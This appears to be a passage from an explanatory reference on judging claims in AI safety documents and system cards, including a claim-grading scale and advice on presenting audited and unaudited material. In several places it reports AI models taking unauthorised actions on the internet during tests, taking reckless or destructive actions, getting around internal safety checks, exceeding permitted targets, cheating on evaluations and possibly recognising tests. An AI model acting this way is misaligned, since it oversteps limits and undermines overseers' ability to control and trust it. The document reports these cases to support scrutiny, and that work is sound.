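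ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but similar testing errors could affect safety claims, since developers often argue that a model isn't capable enough to do much harm. If a company tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons with software that made it forget its earlier reasoning, the model might appear to fall below a threshold it would cross in normal use. OpenAI investigated a disappointing score on a puzzle game, but companies have less reason to look for such errors in tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score there is good news for them.

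### A benchmark with broken questions

The test itself can also be faulty. SWE-bench Pro measures whether a model can make changes to real software, and OpenAI tracks results on such tests partly to inform safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro because an older test had become unreliable. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July.

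OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this reversal. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4 percent of the full set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews led to a count of 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two. It could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

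These faults can lower or raise scores. Some tasks reject good solutions because the tests require details missing from the instructions, which makes a model seem weaker than it is. Others accept incomplete solutions because the tests check too little. The engineers found the second problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, more than twice as many as the agents did.

The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70 percent, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding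 that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

A developer that cited a SWE-bench Pro score in a system card that spring could have calculated it correctly, and readers would still have learned less about the model than they thought. They could not have known this until someone audited the test.

### How quickly the documents go out of date

Some statements are accurate when published but outdated within days. The system card released with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, described safeguards against using the model to help build competing frontier models. By June 11, Anthropic had changed how those safeguards worked, and it rewrote the description in the card.

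Risk ratings last longer, but not always by much. On June 25, Anthropic corrected its summary to show that the risk from misaligned behaviour was "very low". On August 14, it raised the rating for such behaviour in high-stakes settings to "low", attributing the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain. According to Claude's review for the August report, senior staff had argued on both sides.

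A rating can also stay the same while its meaning changes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, changing it from AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might give potential weapon builders significant help, but judged that the models did not meet the new threshold. A reader who compared only the words "below the threshold" in two editions would miss the change in definition.

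The latest system card may not cover Anthropic's most capable model either. In August, the company disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through the company's full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic had no plans to release it.

### What developers had written before the 2026 incidents

Days after Anthropic disclosed its three incidents of unauthorised access in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

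Anthropic had described similar behaviour before the tests, and readers who took its warnings seriously would not have been very surprised by the results. It wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. In an April update on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that the model could use "concerning actions" to get around obstacles. In June it added that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that measurements of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

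The circumstances were harder to predict. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing. In the three cases it disclosed in July, an outside firm's test environment was also misconfigured, giving the models internet access. The British institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In the summary of its June card, Anthropic mentioned new routes to harm from Fable 5's general release, but not from the tests.

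Anthropic had also admitted in April to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not think they posed a significant risk. Those errors may have been different from the one that let Claude reach the internet. Still, the company seems to have been better at describing how its models behaved than at judging how much its own procedures could go wrong.

OpenAI's evidence on this behaviour came from a test it built after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The test measures whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products. A similar test should have easily detected such common behaviour earlier.

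OpenAI reported a rate of 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a big improvement on the same test, but Astra may still sometimes exceed its permissions. For example, if OpenAI had run 100 independent cases and seen no violations, the true rate on such tasks could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. It could be higher on tasks that differ from those in the test, which OpenAI wrote with a known incident in mind.

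### Claims that outsiders have confirmed

Test scores are the easiest claims to confirm. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports that the center reproduced the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI ran the benchmark properly and reported the result correctly. But the center used the same benchmark, so the matching scores don't rule out errors caused by the benchmark's broken tasks.

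Outsiders have also supported some broader judgements. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR gave a similar reason for accepting Anthropic's rating on automated research.

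This kind of confirmation works better for some claims than for others. If a developer claims that its model can't automate a field of science, months of public use would probably reveal a serious mistake. A claim that catastrophe is very unlikely is much harder to test, because even if the chance were 1 percent, which many people would consider alarmingly high, there would be no catastrophe 99 times out of 100.

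### Why nobody can calculate an overall error rate

The known cases don't show what share of the claims in safety documents is wrong, because they aren't a random sample. Outsiders check what they have access to, such as published scores, or what looks suspicious. Developers correct the errors they happen to notice, and some publish their corrections more openly than others.

Suppose outsiders check 50 of the 1,000 claims in a system card and find five errors. That is 10 percent of the checked claims, but the error rate for the whole card could be anything from 0.5 percent, if the other 950 are all correct, to 95.5 percent, if they are all wrong. The true rate is surely nowhere near the upper end, but the count alone can't show that. The outsiders may have picked the most doubtful claims, in which case 10 percent is too high. They may also have been unable to check claims about internal procedures,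 an area in which Anthropic's missing classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months.

A company that searches hard for its own mistakes can have a worse record than one that doesn't, because undetected errors aren't counted. If Anthropic had never found the setting that turned off its classifiers, its February rating would still stand, and the company would have one fewer correction on its record.

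A single error rate would also mean little, because errors differ so much in importance. A misspelt model name and a missing biological safeguard would each count as one error.

An auditor with access to a company's records could better estimate a document's accuracy by checking a random sample of its claims. If four claims in a sample of 100 proved wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for the document's error rate would run from about 1 to 10 percent. The auditor would still need another way to look for omissions, because a sample of the document's claims can't include facts the company left out.

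## Grading a safety document claim by claim

Buyers, insurers and regulators have to decide which statements in a safety document to rely on, even though nobody can work out an error rate for the whole document. They can grade each claim by who outside the company has checked it. The five-grade scale below is this reference's own synthesis, and no standard-setter has issued or tested it. It measures only outside support, so a claim with the lowest grade may still be accurate.

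### Splitting and sorting the claims

The reader splits the document into separate claims, sorts them by type, and matches each one to any assurance or outside review. Before grading a claim, the reader checks that it and the matching assurance or review concern the same version and date. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, so few people will want to grade everything in it. It makes sense to start with the few claims that would change the reader's decision if they were false.

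One passage can contain several claims. In that card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 getting around safety checks inside the company. It says these made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Someone with the logs could recompute the percentage, but the explanation of what the model was trying to do is an interpretation. The list of claims should also include the unstated one that the monitoring catches most such cases, because the percentage means little without it.

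Each claim is a fact, a measurement, a forecast or a judgement. An outsider can check a fact, such as the date of a test, against records, and can check a measurement by repeating it. They can examine only the method and assumptions behind a forecast until the outcome is known. A judgement, such as "the risk is low", depends on how someone weighs the evidence, so two competent reviewers with the same files may disagree. People often treat support for a measurement as support for the judgement a company draws from it, and sorting the claims first helps prevent this.

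The eight checks for finding where the assurance stops show whether an assurance report covers a claim. Versions and dates matter for outside reviews too. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk. By the Mythos 5.1 card of September 1, the company's rating was "low", so an outside comment on one rating doesn't support the other.

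### The five grades

| Grade | Outside support for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A practitioner's assurance conclusion covers it | EY's conclusion on Meta's content figures |
| B | A practitioner's work covers only part of it, or produces findings without a conclusion | A refusal rate that an accountant recalculated under agreed-upon procedures |
| C | An outside body examined it without giving an assurance conclusion | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
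| D | None, but the company published enough detail for a competent outsider to repeat the work | A benchmark score with the model version, settings and scoring rule |
| E | None, and outsiders could not repeat the work | "Our safeguards are robust" |

The reader should write the level of assurance next to an A, because "A, limited" can mean much less checking than "A, reasonable". Agreed-upon procedures belong under B. They aren't strictly assurance, but the practitioner follows a published standard and has to report every result. The claim that a company has a process for assessing risk also gets a B if the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes model development.

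Some claims depend on several others. For example, a company may write that its model is safe because it failed a test of weapons capability and no user can remove its safeguards, when an outsider has examined only the test. The combined claim gets the lowest grade of any claim it depends on.

C covers the widest range of work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the final model and could read its raw reasoning, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR also found that its main measurement depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, so the evaluation didn't fully settle the question. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft of an internal review for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February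 risk report. METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on evidence the public can't see.

A grade of C needs a short note on what the outsider could see, who could change the text and, most importantly, whether the outsider agreed. METR examined Anthropic's February argument about automated research and found its support inadequate. That claim would get "C, disputed", which a cautious reader might trust less than an undisputed D. Similarly, if a practitioner gave an adverse conclusion on a figure, the reader should reject the figure rather than give it an A.

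### Liability and track record

Legal liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean anyone has checked a particular claim. California's SB 53 applies equally to a developer's best-tested statement about catastrophic risk and to its vaguest one. If liability raised the grade, both statements would get higher grades and the reader would no longer see the difference between them.

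A developer's record doesn't show whether a particular claim is accurate. Anthropic's habit of publishing corrections is a good sign, but it would not have helped anyone guess in February 2026 that the company's biological classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms. Counting past errors would also penalise the companies that look hardest for them.

Both are still useful as notes beside the grade. Suppose two developers make the same E-grade claim, one in a blog post and the other in the final prospectus for a share offering. A reader can reasonably trust the prospectus somewhat more, and "E, in prospectus" records the reason without implying that an outsider checked the claim.

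### How little a read adds

A claim keeps its grade if a financial auditor has only read it as "other information". A calculation with invented numbers shows how little that reading may add.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are false. An auditor catches 20 percent of the false claims, and the company deletes them. Of the 980 claims left, 80 are false, or about 8.2 percent. If the auditor caught 90 percent instead, 10 of the remaining 910 would be false, or about 1.1 percent. In general, if a share *f* of the claims is false and a check catches a share *d* of those, the share of false claims among the ones left is *f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

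These percentages are assumptions, not measurements of safety documents. The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects a true claim. If the checker wrongly rejected 5 percent of the true claims, the company would lose 45 of them, and a third of the rejected claims would be true. Readers would hardly notice, because the share of false claims among those remaining would rise only to about 1.2 percent.

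The assumption that the checker is equally likely to catch any false claim is more doubtful. A financial auditor would probably catch more false claims about spending than about how a model behaves. If half of the 100 false claims were about the model and the auditor missed all of them, the auditor could still catch 20 percent overall, but a reader interested only in the model would have gained nothing. The calculation also excludes omissions.

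### Four claims about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its system card on September 22, 2026. No practitioner's conclusion covers the card, so none of the four claims below can get an A or a B.

Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 57.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test measures how well a model completes complex professional tasks by typing commands into a computer. The scores differ by 8.5 percentage points, which the article wrongly describes as "8.5% higher efficiency", although the scores don't measure efficiency.

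This measurement contains two claims. Opus 5.5 is on sale, so anyone who can obtain the tasks can check its score. The claim about that score gets a D, provided the card gives the software, the effort setting (how much reasoning the model does) and the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) warns that performance may vary with the task, tools and effort.

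The comparison with Astra needs the same details for both models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it generally takes rivals' figures from their own published results or from public leaderboards. If it did so here, the two models may have been tested under different conditions. The claim that Opus 5.5 is better than Astra at these tasks gets an E until a reader can rule that out.

In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that it measured the pace of its own development and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this. The claim is mostly a measurement, but someone had to judge how much of any speed-up to attribute to AI and how long it must last to count as sustained.

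METR (2026) did the external testing without pay. It had access to the model for ten business days through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, and gave the model five tasks. The evaluation was relevant to the claim because one of METR's two main questions was whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5. But METR stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The five tasks could show how well the model does research, but they could not by themselves show how fast Anthropic's staff work. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The claim gets a C, with a note that the examination was brief.

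Six weeks later, METR published a much deeper study, based on about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

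If 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the twofold threshold. The same calculation gives about 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. METR's best estimate is therefore compatible with what Anthropic wrote in September, but only by a narrow margin.

The figure also rose quickly from one document to the next. thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 card. Infobae gives 1.7 times from the later Claude Haiku 5.5 card, and explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Anyone who relies on the September claim should therefore give its date and check it again soon. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would report on where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development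 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. This is a judgement, which Anthropic explains by saying that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the company's tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

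The claim therefore relies on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". The corresponding passage in the Opus 5.5 summary omits that phrase, so a reader who starts with the newer card could easily think the company was surer than it was.

The Opus 5.5 summary mentions external testing for the speed-up claim but not for this one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design, but that doesn't support the claim unless readers know what Frontier Design tested. SecureBio's review covers the August risk report, which Anthropic published before it released this model. The judgement gets an E, which would rise to a C if the card's biology chapter describes an outside examination of it. It probably can't get a D, because publishing the full tests could help people who want to build weapons. Anthropic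 released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the release decision did not depend on this judgement alone.

**Misalignment risk is "low".** Anthropic writes that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low, as set out in its August risk report. A reader has to assess the August argument separately from the assumption that it still holds for a new model.

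METR reviewed the August argument in October, so that part now gets a C, although the argument had no published outside review on the day Opus 5.5 came out. The second part has less support because METR said its evaluation of Opus 5.5 did not attempt to assess the model's alignment, which leaves only Anthropic's own tests. In the August report, Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Both are reasons to examine each new model separately. The rating for Opus 5.5 gets an E, with a note that METR has reviewed the argument behind it.

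### Why one grade for the card would mislead

The grades for the claims in this small sample range from C to E. If one of them had to represent the whole card, Anthropic would be tempted to choose the highest and a critic the lowest. An average would be no better, because good support for a coding score can't make up for missing support on weapons.

Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5 mentioned METR's testing just before the results of Anthropic's own behavioural audit. Business Today then reported, under the topic of safety, that outside evaluators including METR had tested the model thoroughly. It followed this with Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to exceed its boundaries. A reader would naturally conclude that METR had checked that claim, but METR had left alignment out of its evaluation.

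### How much support a decision needs

The right grade depends on what happens if the claim is false. Suppose relying on a false claim would cost a company $2 million. Under the assumptions in the earlier calculation, replacing a read with a thorough examination cuts the chance of that loss from 8.2 to 1.1 percent, which is worth about $140,000 on average. The same improvement is worth about $350 to a buyer who would lose only a $5,000 subscription.

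For a low-stakes purchase, such as a writing assistant whose work an employee will check, a D is enough and an E is often acceptable. The buyer can learn more by trying the model for a week on their own tasks than by reading an outside review of a benchmark.

A hospital that wants a model to help choose treatments, or a bank that lets one move money, should ask for at least an undisputed C on every claim the deployment depends on. The outside examination should cover the version the customer will use. Claims about security controls can often get an A from a SOC 2 report. Claims about the model's behaviour currently rarely get above C, so the customer should also limit the damage a false claim could cause, for example by requiring a person to approve each payment.

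An insurer that uses a developer's misuse rate to set premiums would repeat any error in the rate in every policy it priced, so it should want an A or at least a B for the rate. For a judgement such as "the risk is low", it can expect at best a C, and should read the outsider's objections as closely as the conclusion. Regulators can often demand the evidence itself, and low grades can help them decide where to look first.

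Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements for areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that knows it will have to pay for harm from AI has a much better reason to ask what supports a developer's claims.

### What to request when the grade is too low

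A reader can often raise a claim from E to D by asking for the missing details of a test, including the model version, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. To raise it from D to C, the reader can ask an outside group to repeat the test, or ask whether one already has. A B usually requires the developer to hire a practitioner. A large customer could ask to help choose the procedures, since the developer may otherwise pick checks it knows it will pass.

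| Claim about Opus 5.5 | Current grade | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench score | D | A run of Opus 5.5 and Astra by one outsider with the same software |
| No sustained AI-attributable doubling | C | The definition of "sustained", and an updated figure that includes unreleased models |
| Below the threshold for novel weapons | E | A biosecurity group's report on this model, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |
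| Misalignment risk is "low" | E | An outside review of whether the August argument holds for Opus 5.5, and notice of any change in the rating |

Small customers have little chance of getting most of this. A developer may refuse for a good security reason or because it has too many requests, so a refusal isn't evidence that a claim is false. A customer can still run its own trial, give the model fewer permissions, or ask for a contract it can end if the developer withdraws the claim.

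### A scoring framework, and the problem of false precision

In Samadi's (2026) *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, a reader scores a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, including the evidence about capabilities, the decision rule and the plans for monitoring. The weighted scores add up to a total out of 100. Safeguards and the risk that remains after them count the most, at 18 points, because Samadi thinks many public safety claims fail there. The reader separately rates confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low.

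Samadi applies this to OpenAI's promise to publish information about its safety tests for major deployments. The promise gets 3 out of 4 for scope because OpenAI specifies which deployments and risks it covers but keeps some discretion over what counts as "major". It gets 2 for evidence about capabilities because OpenAI promises to disclose its evaluations but doesn't describe its methods.

Samadi's score measures how well a public document supports a claim, while the five grades record whether an outsider has checked it. A developer that described an in-house test very well could score highly with Samadi and still get a D. METR's November study is the opposite case, because METR had deep access but Anthropic's redactions removed much of the key evidence from the public text. A reader with enough time could use both methods, and Samadi's categories are a good checklist for deciding between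 D and E.

Any grading system can make an opinion look more exact than it is. Samadi calls the weights "intentionally approximate", but two readers who differ by one point in every category will end up 25 points apart on the same claim. Letter grades avoid this arithmetic, but A to E look like equal steps in reliability when they aren't. A buyer may be safer with a D-grade measurement they can repeat in an afternoon than with a C-grade claim that rests on ten days of someone else's testing.

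Most boundaries between grades depend on facts a second reader can look up, such as whether a signed conclusion covers the claim or a named outsider examined it. The line between D and E is the least exact, because people will disagree about how much detail is enough to repeat a test. Two colleagues can measure this disagreement by grading the same 20 claims separately. If they differ on more than two or three, they should agree on a written rule for difficult cases and use the lower grade for any they still can't settle.

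## Publishing audited and unaudited material together without misleading readers

Most readers of a safety document will form an impression of the whole page, including its links and logos, rather than assess each claim separately. Accounting researchers have tested how these features affect investors, and their results are a reasonable starting point for developers deciding how to present a system card alongside an assurance report.

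### Experiments on links and labels

In an early experiment, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2001, Frank Hodge asked investors to judge a company's earnings potential from its audited financial statements and an optimistic, unaudited letter from its management. Some read the material on hyperlinked web pages and others on paper. The web readers more often mistook unaudited information for audited, and they rated the unaudited information as more credible than the paper readers did. Investors who found it more credible also judged the company's earnings potential to be higher.

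*Internet Financial Reporting* (Kelton, 2006) reports error rates of 37 percent for people reading on the web with hyperlinks and 22 percent for people reading on paper. Adding an "AUDITED/NOT AUDITED" label reduced the effects of the links, which is encouraging for publishers because a label takes almost no effort to add.

Hodge compared linked web pages with paper, so reading from a screen might explain part of the difference. Kelton added a group who used a website without hyperlinks. Her participants, graduate business students, judged a company with poor results, and some also read an upbeat letter from its management. The paper readers took longest and judged the company's current condition most accurately. Students with hyperlinks were the fastest and made some judgements better than those who used the website without hyperlinks. Kelton didn't test whether people could tell what an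 auditor had covered, so her results don't contradict Hodge's, but they are a reason not to attribute the difference to hyperlinks alone.

Links can be useful. Durney's *Connecting the Dots* tested links from a company's risk warnings to the lines in its accounts that those risks could affect, and found that they significantly changed retail investors' judgements. An American Accounting Association summary of similar research reports no significant difference among 92 professional investors, who may have made the connection without help. A developer should probably keep the links between its documents, but it should label them.

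### Experiments on partly assured reports

Professionals can be swayed by presentation too. Reimsbach, Hahn and Gürtürk, in *Integrated Reporting and Assurance of Sustainability Information*, gave 104 analysts and fund managers the same facts about a fictitious company. Some received its sustainability data in the same report as its audited accounts, and others received two separate reports. The data was either assured or not. These are the average ratings of the company's sustainability performance, from 0 to 10:

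| Sustainability data | Separate reports | Combined report |
|---|---|---|
| Assured | 6.90 | 6.96 |
| Not assured | 4.14 | 5.71 |

Investors gave a rating 1.57 points higher when unassured data appeared in the same report as audited accounts. Reimsbach and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which the audit of the accounts improves people's impression of the rest of the report. The statistical support is strongest for this rating. On the same test, the effect was not significant for how much weight the investors gave the data or how attractive they found the company. A second test supported all three results, but that could be mainly because assured data scored higher overall.

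Assurance also raised the company's rating in both formats, although the facts were identical. The investors seem to have taken assurance that the data was accurate as evidence that the company had performed well. Readers of a system card could make the same mistake and view a poor refusal rate more favorably because an auditor had confirmed it.

However, readers may skip a document that is published separately. Of the 55 investors who received two reports, 14 never opened the one on sustainability. A developer that keeps its safety material well away from its audited documents may avoid the halo effect but lose about a quarter of its readers.

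In *Auditing Non-GAAP Measures*, Anderson, Hobson and Sommerfeldt (2021) gave investors a performance measure from outside the standard accounting rules. When the measure was a poor guide to the company, investors rightly ignored it if it was unaudited but used it if it was audited. A developer that pays for assurance on an uninformative safety figure, such as the refusal rate for very easy requests, could therefore leave readers worse off than if the figure were unaudited.

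The main evidence against marking assured items individually comes from *Too Good To Be True* (Baier, Göttsche and colleagues, 2021), a study of sustainability reports in which only selected topics had assurance. Such partial assurance is common. The paper cites a review by Gürtürk and Hahn of 61 assurance statements, 87 percent of which left out parts of the report. Readers found a report more credible if the assured topics were the more important ones, but only when the assurance statement alone named those topics. When visual marks throughout the report showed which topics were assured, assuring the more important ones made the report less credible.

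Baier and colleagues think readers mistook the marks for an attempt to impress them, and advise companies not to make the marking more explicit. This advice makes sense for a company that mainly wants people to believe its report. But a publisher trying not to mislead anyone should care more about whether readers know which topics had assurance, and the researchers measured only credibility. A small symbol with a plain explanation might also look less like advertising than a badge.

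### Experiments on the auditor's "other information" section

Financial auditors have standard wording for material they have read but not audited. In *Investigating investors' reactions to the consistency check paragraph in the auditor's report*, Harding, Hoang and Khan compared this wording with stronger wording from the Netherlands, with assurance on the non-financial information, and with no paragraph. They report recruiting 336 participants online, all nonprofessional investors.

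Investors found the information about as reliable with the standard paragraph as with no paragraph. With the Dutch wording, they trusted it as much as if a practitioner had given assurance on it. The difference was only marginally significant. Harding and colleagues present the Dutch wording as an improvement because it makes the paragraph more useful. It could also be dangerous, because a check that two texts are consistent is not assurance that either is true.

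Actual investors don't seem to react to the standard section either. *Investors' and Analysts' Reactions to Other Information Disclosure on the Auditor's Report* (Liu, 2021) examined 1,155 annual filings by large Canadian companies from 2016 to 2019, a period that included the section's introduction. Neither share prices over three days nor analysts' forecasts responded differently to management's commentary when the auditor's report mentioned it. Liu takes this as a sign that the section adds little information but also creates no false confidence, though the result would be equally expected if hardly anyone read the section.

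### How far this applies to system cards

None of these experiments used a safety document. Investors usually know that an auditor checks a company's accounts, while someone reading about a new model may never have heard of a SOC 2 report. Hodge's unaudited letter also concerned the same business results as the audited statements, whereas a SOC 2 report on security has almost nothing to do with how a model answers questions about viruses, so confusing the two is a bigger mistake.

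The tendency to blend audited and unaudited material probably carries over to AI safety documents, because it affected professionals reading about their own field, but the size of the effect could be quite different. A developer can measure it by showing two groups different versions of a page and asking whether an outsider had checked a particular statement. If each person classified one statement, about 140 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as Hodge's.

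### Steps for the publisher

No standard-setter has issued a procedure for publishing a system card beside an assurance report. The seven steps below draw on the experiments and on mistakes developers have made.

1. List every document and its status. Include launch pages and blog posts, because many people read nothing else. Record who checked each document, what kind of conclusion they gave and which pages it covers. If nobody outside the company checked it, write "unaudited".

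2. Reconcile any figure or rating that appears more than once. The invented developer whose safety budget didn't match its accounts would add a sentence about shared computing costs. Ratings in words need the same check, as Anthropic's mismatched summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. It helps to make one person responsible for each figure, so that a change reaches every copy.

3. Mark assured items individually. Put the symbol beside the figure, not at the top of the page, and state the level of assurance next to it. Leave the company's explanation of the figure unmarked. On a website, add the status of the destination to each link, for example "system card (unaudited)".

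4. State versions and dates. Readers need the version of the model that staff tested, the date of the document and the period of any assurance report. Repeat the first two in the footer of every page, because people share single pages and screenshots. Mark old notices as replaced, so that nobody finds two "most recent" reports.

5. Keep the practitioner's name and logo off unassured pages. Pike and Lanis (2003), in *Hyperlinking Audited Financial Statements to Unaudited Information*, argued that a logo from WebTrust, an accountants' assurance service for websites, might worsen the confusion Hodge had found. They did not test this, but a logo has no room for an explanation of its scope. If an unassured page has to mention the practitioner, one sentence giving the exact scope is safer.

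6. Get the practitioner's written consent before quoting the assurance report. Ask for approval of the exact words and the page they will appear on, and include the level of assurance and any qualification. Many SOC 2 reports are restricted to certain users, so the practitioner may refuse. The company can then explain how customers can request the report.

7. Log corrections at the front of the document, with the date, the old wording, the new wording and whether the conclusion changed. Keep the earlier version available. If the correction affects an assured figure, tell the practitioner before publishing it, because their conclusion was about the old number.

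A small developer could do most of this in a spreadsheet. The second step takes the most work and is also the most likely to reveal a real error.

### Steps for the practitioner

The practitioner should first identify the covered document in the engagement terms by title, version, date and page numbers. If the client will publish it as a web page, both sides should keep a fixed copy, since the page can change later. The terms can also require the client to show the practitioner any text that mentions them before publishing it.

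The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), which its staff wrote as non-binding guidance, include a good example. The practitioner gives the page range of the assured sustainability report in the first sentence. A separate paragraph covers last year's figures, some of which had limited assurance and the rest none. System cards need similar care because they often compare a new model with an older one. A practitioner who has examined only the new model's refusal rate should make clear that the older model's rate has no assurance.

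Next, the practitioner asks what the client will publish with the document, where and when. A financial auditor can limit these questions to the annual report, but a practitioner who gives assurance on a safety figure has good reason to ask about the launch page and press release too. There is also good reason to ask again just before signing, when the marketing team is more likely to have a draft.

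If the client uses the report misleadingly, the practitioner should object in writing and suggest a replacement sentence. If management refuses, the practitioner can go to the board or, if the contract allows it, withdraw permission to use their name. An outside evaluator can do the same. METR, for example, could have asked Anthropic to state on the Opus 5.5 launch page that METR had not assessed the model's alignment.

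Practitioners also need to be careful with their own wording. The AICPA's heading for the unaudited last section of a SOC 2 report is clumsy but hard to misunderstand, because it includes the words "Not Covered". But Stavrakas writes that the auditor reads this section to make sure it is "accurate and not misleading", although the auditor asks for no evidence. She also says that one benefit of a management response is confidence that the company and its auditor agree. A customer could easily conclude from this that the auditor had endorsed the response.

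### A status statement for a system card

A short statement on the first page can tell readers who checked what. The companies, people and figures in this one are invented:

> Example AI wrote this system card for Example-4, version 4.1, and published it on February 2, 2027. Smith & Co., an accounting firm, gave limited assurance on one figure, the 98 percent refusal rate marked ◆ on page 41. Limited assurance involves much less checking than an audit. No practitioner has given assurance on anything else in this card, including the refusal rate for Example-3, our explanations and our judgement that the risk is low. The Harbour Institute tested the model's knowledge of biology for two weeks in January and disagreed with part of our conclusion. We could not edit its report, which is on its website. Our SOC 2 report covers the security of our business services, not how the model behaves. We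 list corrections on page 2.

The sentence about limited assurance is there because many readers don't know the term. Liu cites a 1982 experiment by Pany and Smith in which investors generally responded the same way to three of four degrees of auditor involvement, even when the researchers specified which one applied. "Much less checking than an audit" is less precise than the IAASB's wording, but more people will understand it.

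A company with the same facts could instead write this:

> Example-4 is our most thoroughly audited model yet. Smith & Co. has verified our safety results, including a 98 percent refusal rate. Our SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certifications confirm that we develop AI responsibly, and leading outside experts tested the model before release. Some information in this card is unaudited.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
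|---|---|
| "our most thoroughly audited model yet" | Smith & Co. examined one figure about the model and gave only limited assurance on it |
| "has verified our safety results, including" | One figure has become all of them, and "verified" suggests a positive conclusion that Smith & Co. did not give |
| "certifications confirm that we develop AI responsibly" | A SOC 2 report is an opinion on controls, not a certification, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is about how the company manages its AI work |
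| "leading outside experts tested the model" | Readers can't look up unnamed experts, and would not guess that these ones disagreed with the company |
| "Some information in this card is unaudited" | Almost all of it is, and readers can't tell which part isn't |

The second version also has no model version, dates or page numbers, so a reader who wanted to check it would not know where to look. Only the last sentence is strictly true, and it does little to correct the others. A reader who noticed it would probably assume the unaudited part was small.

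### Are disclaimers any use?

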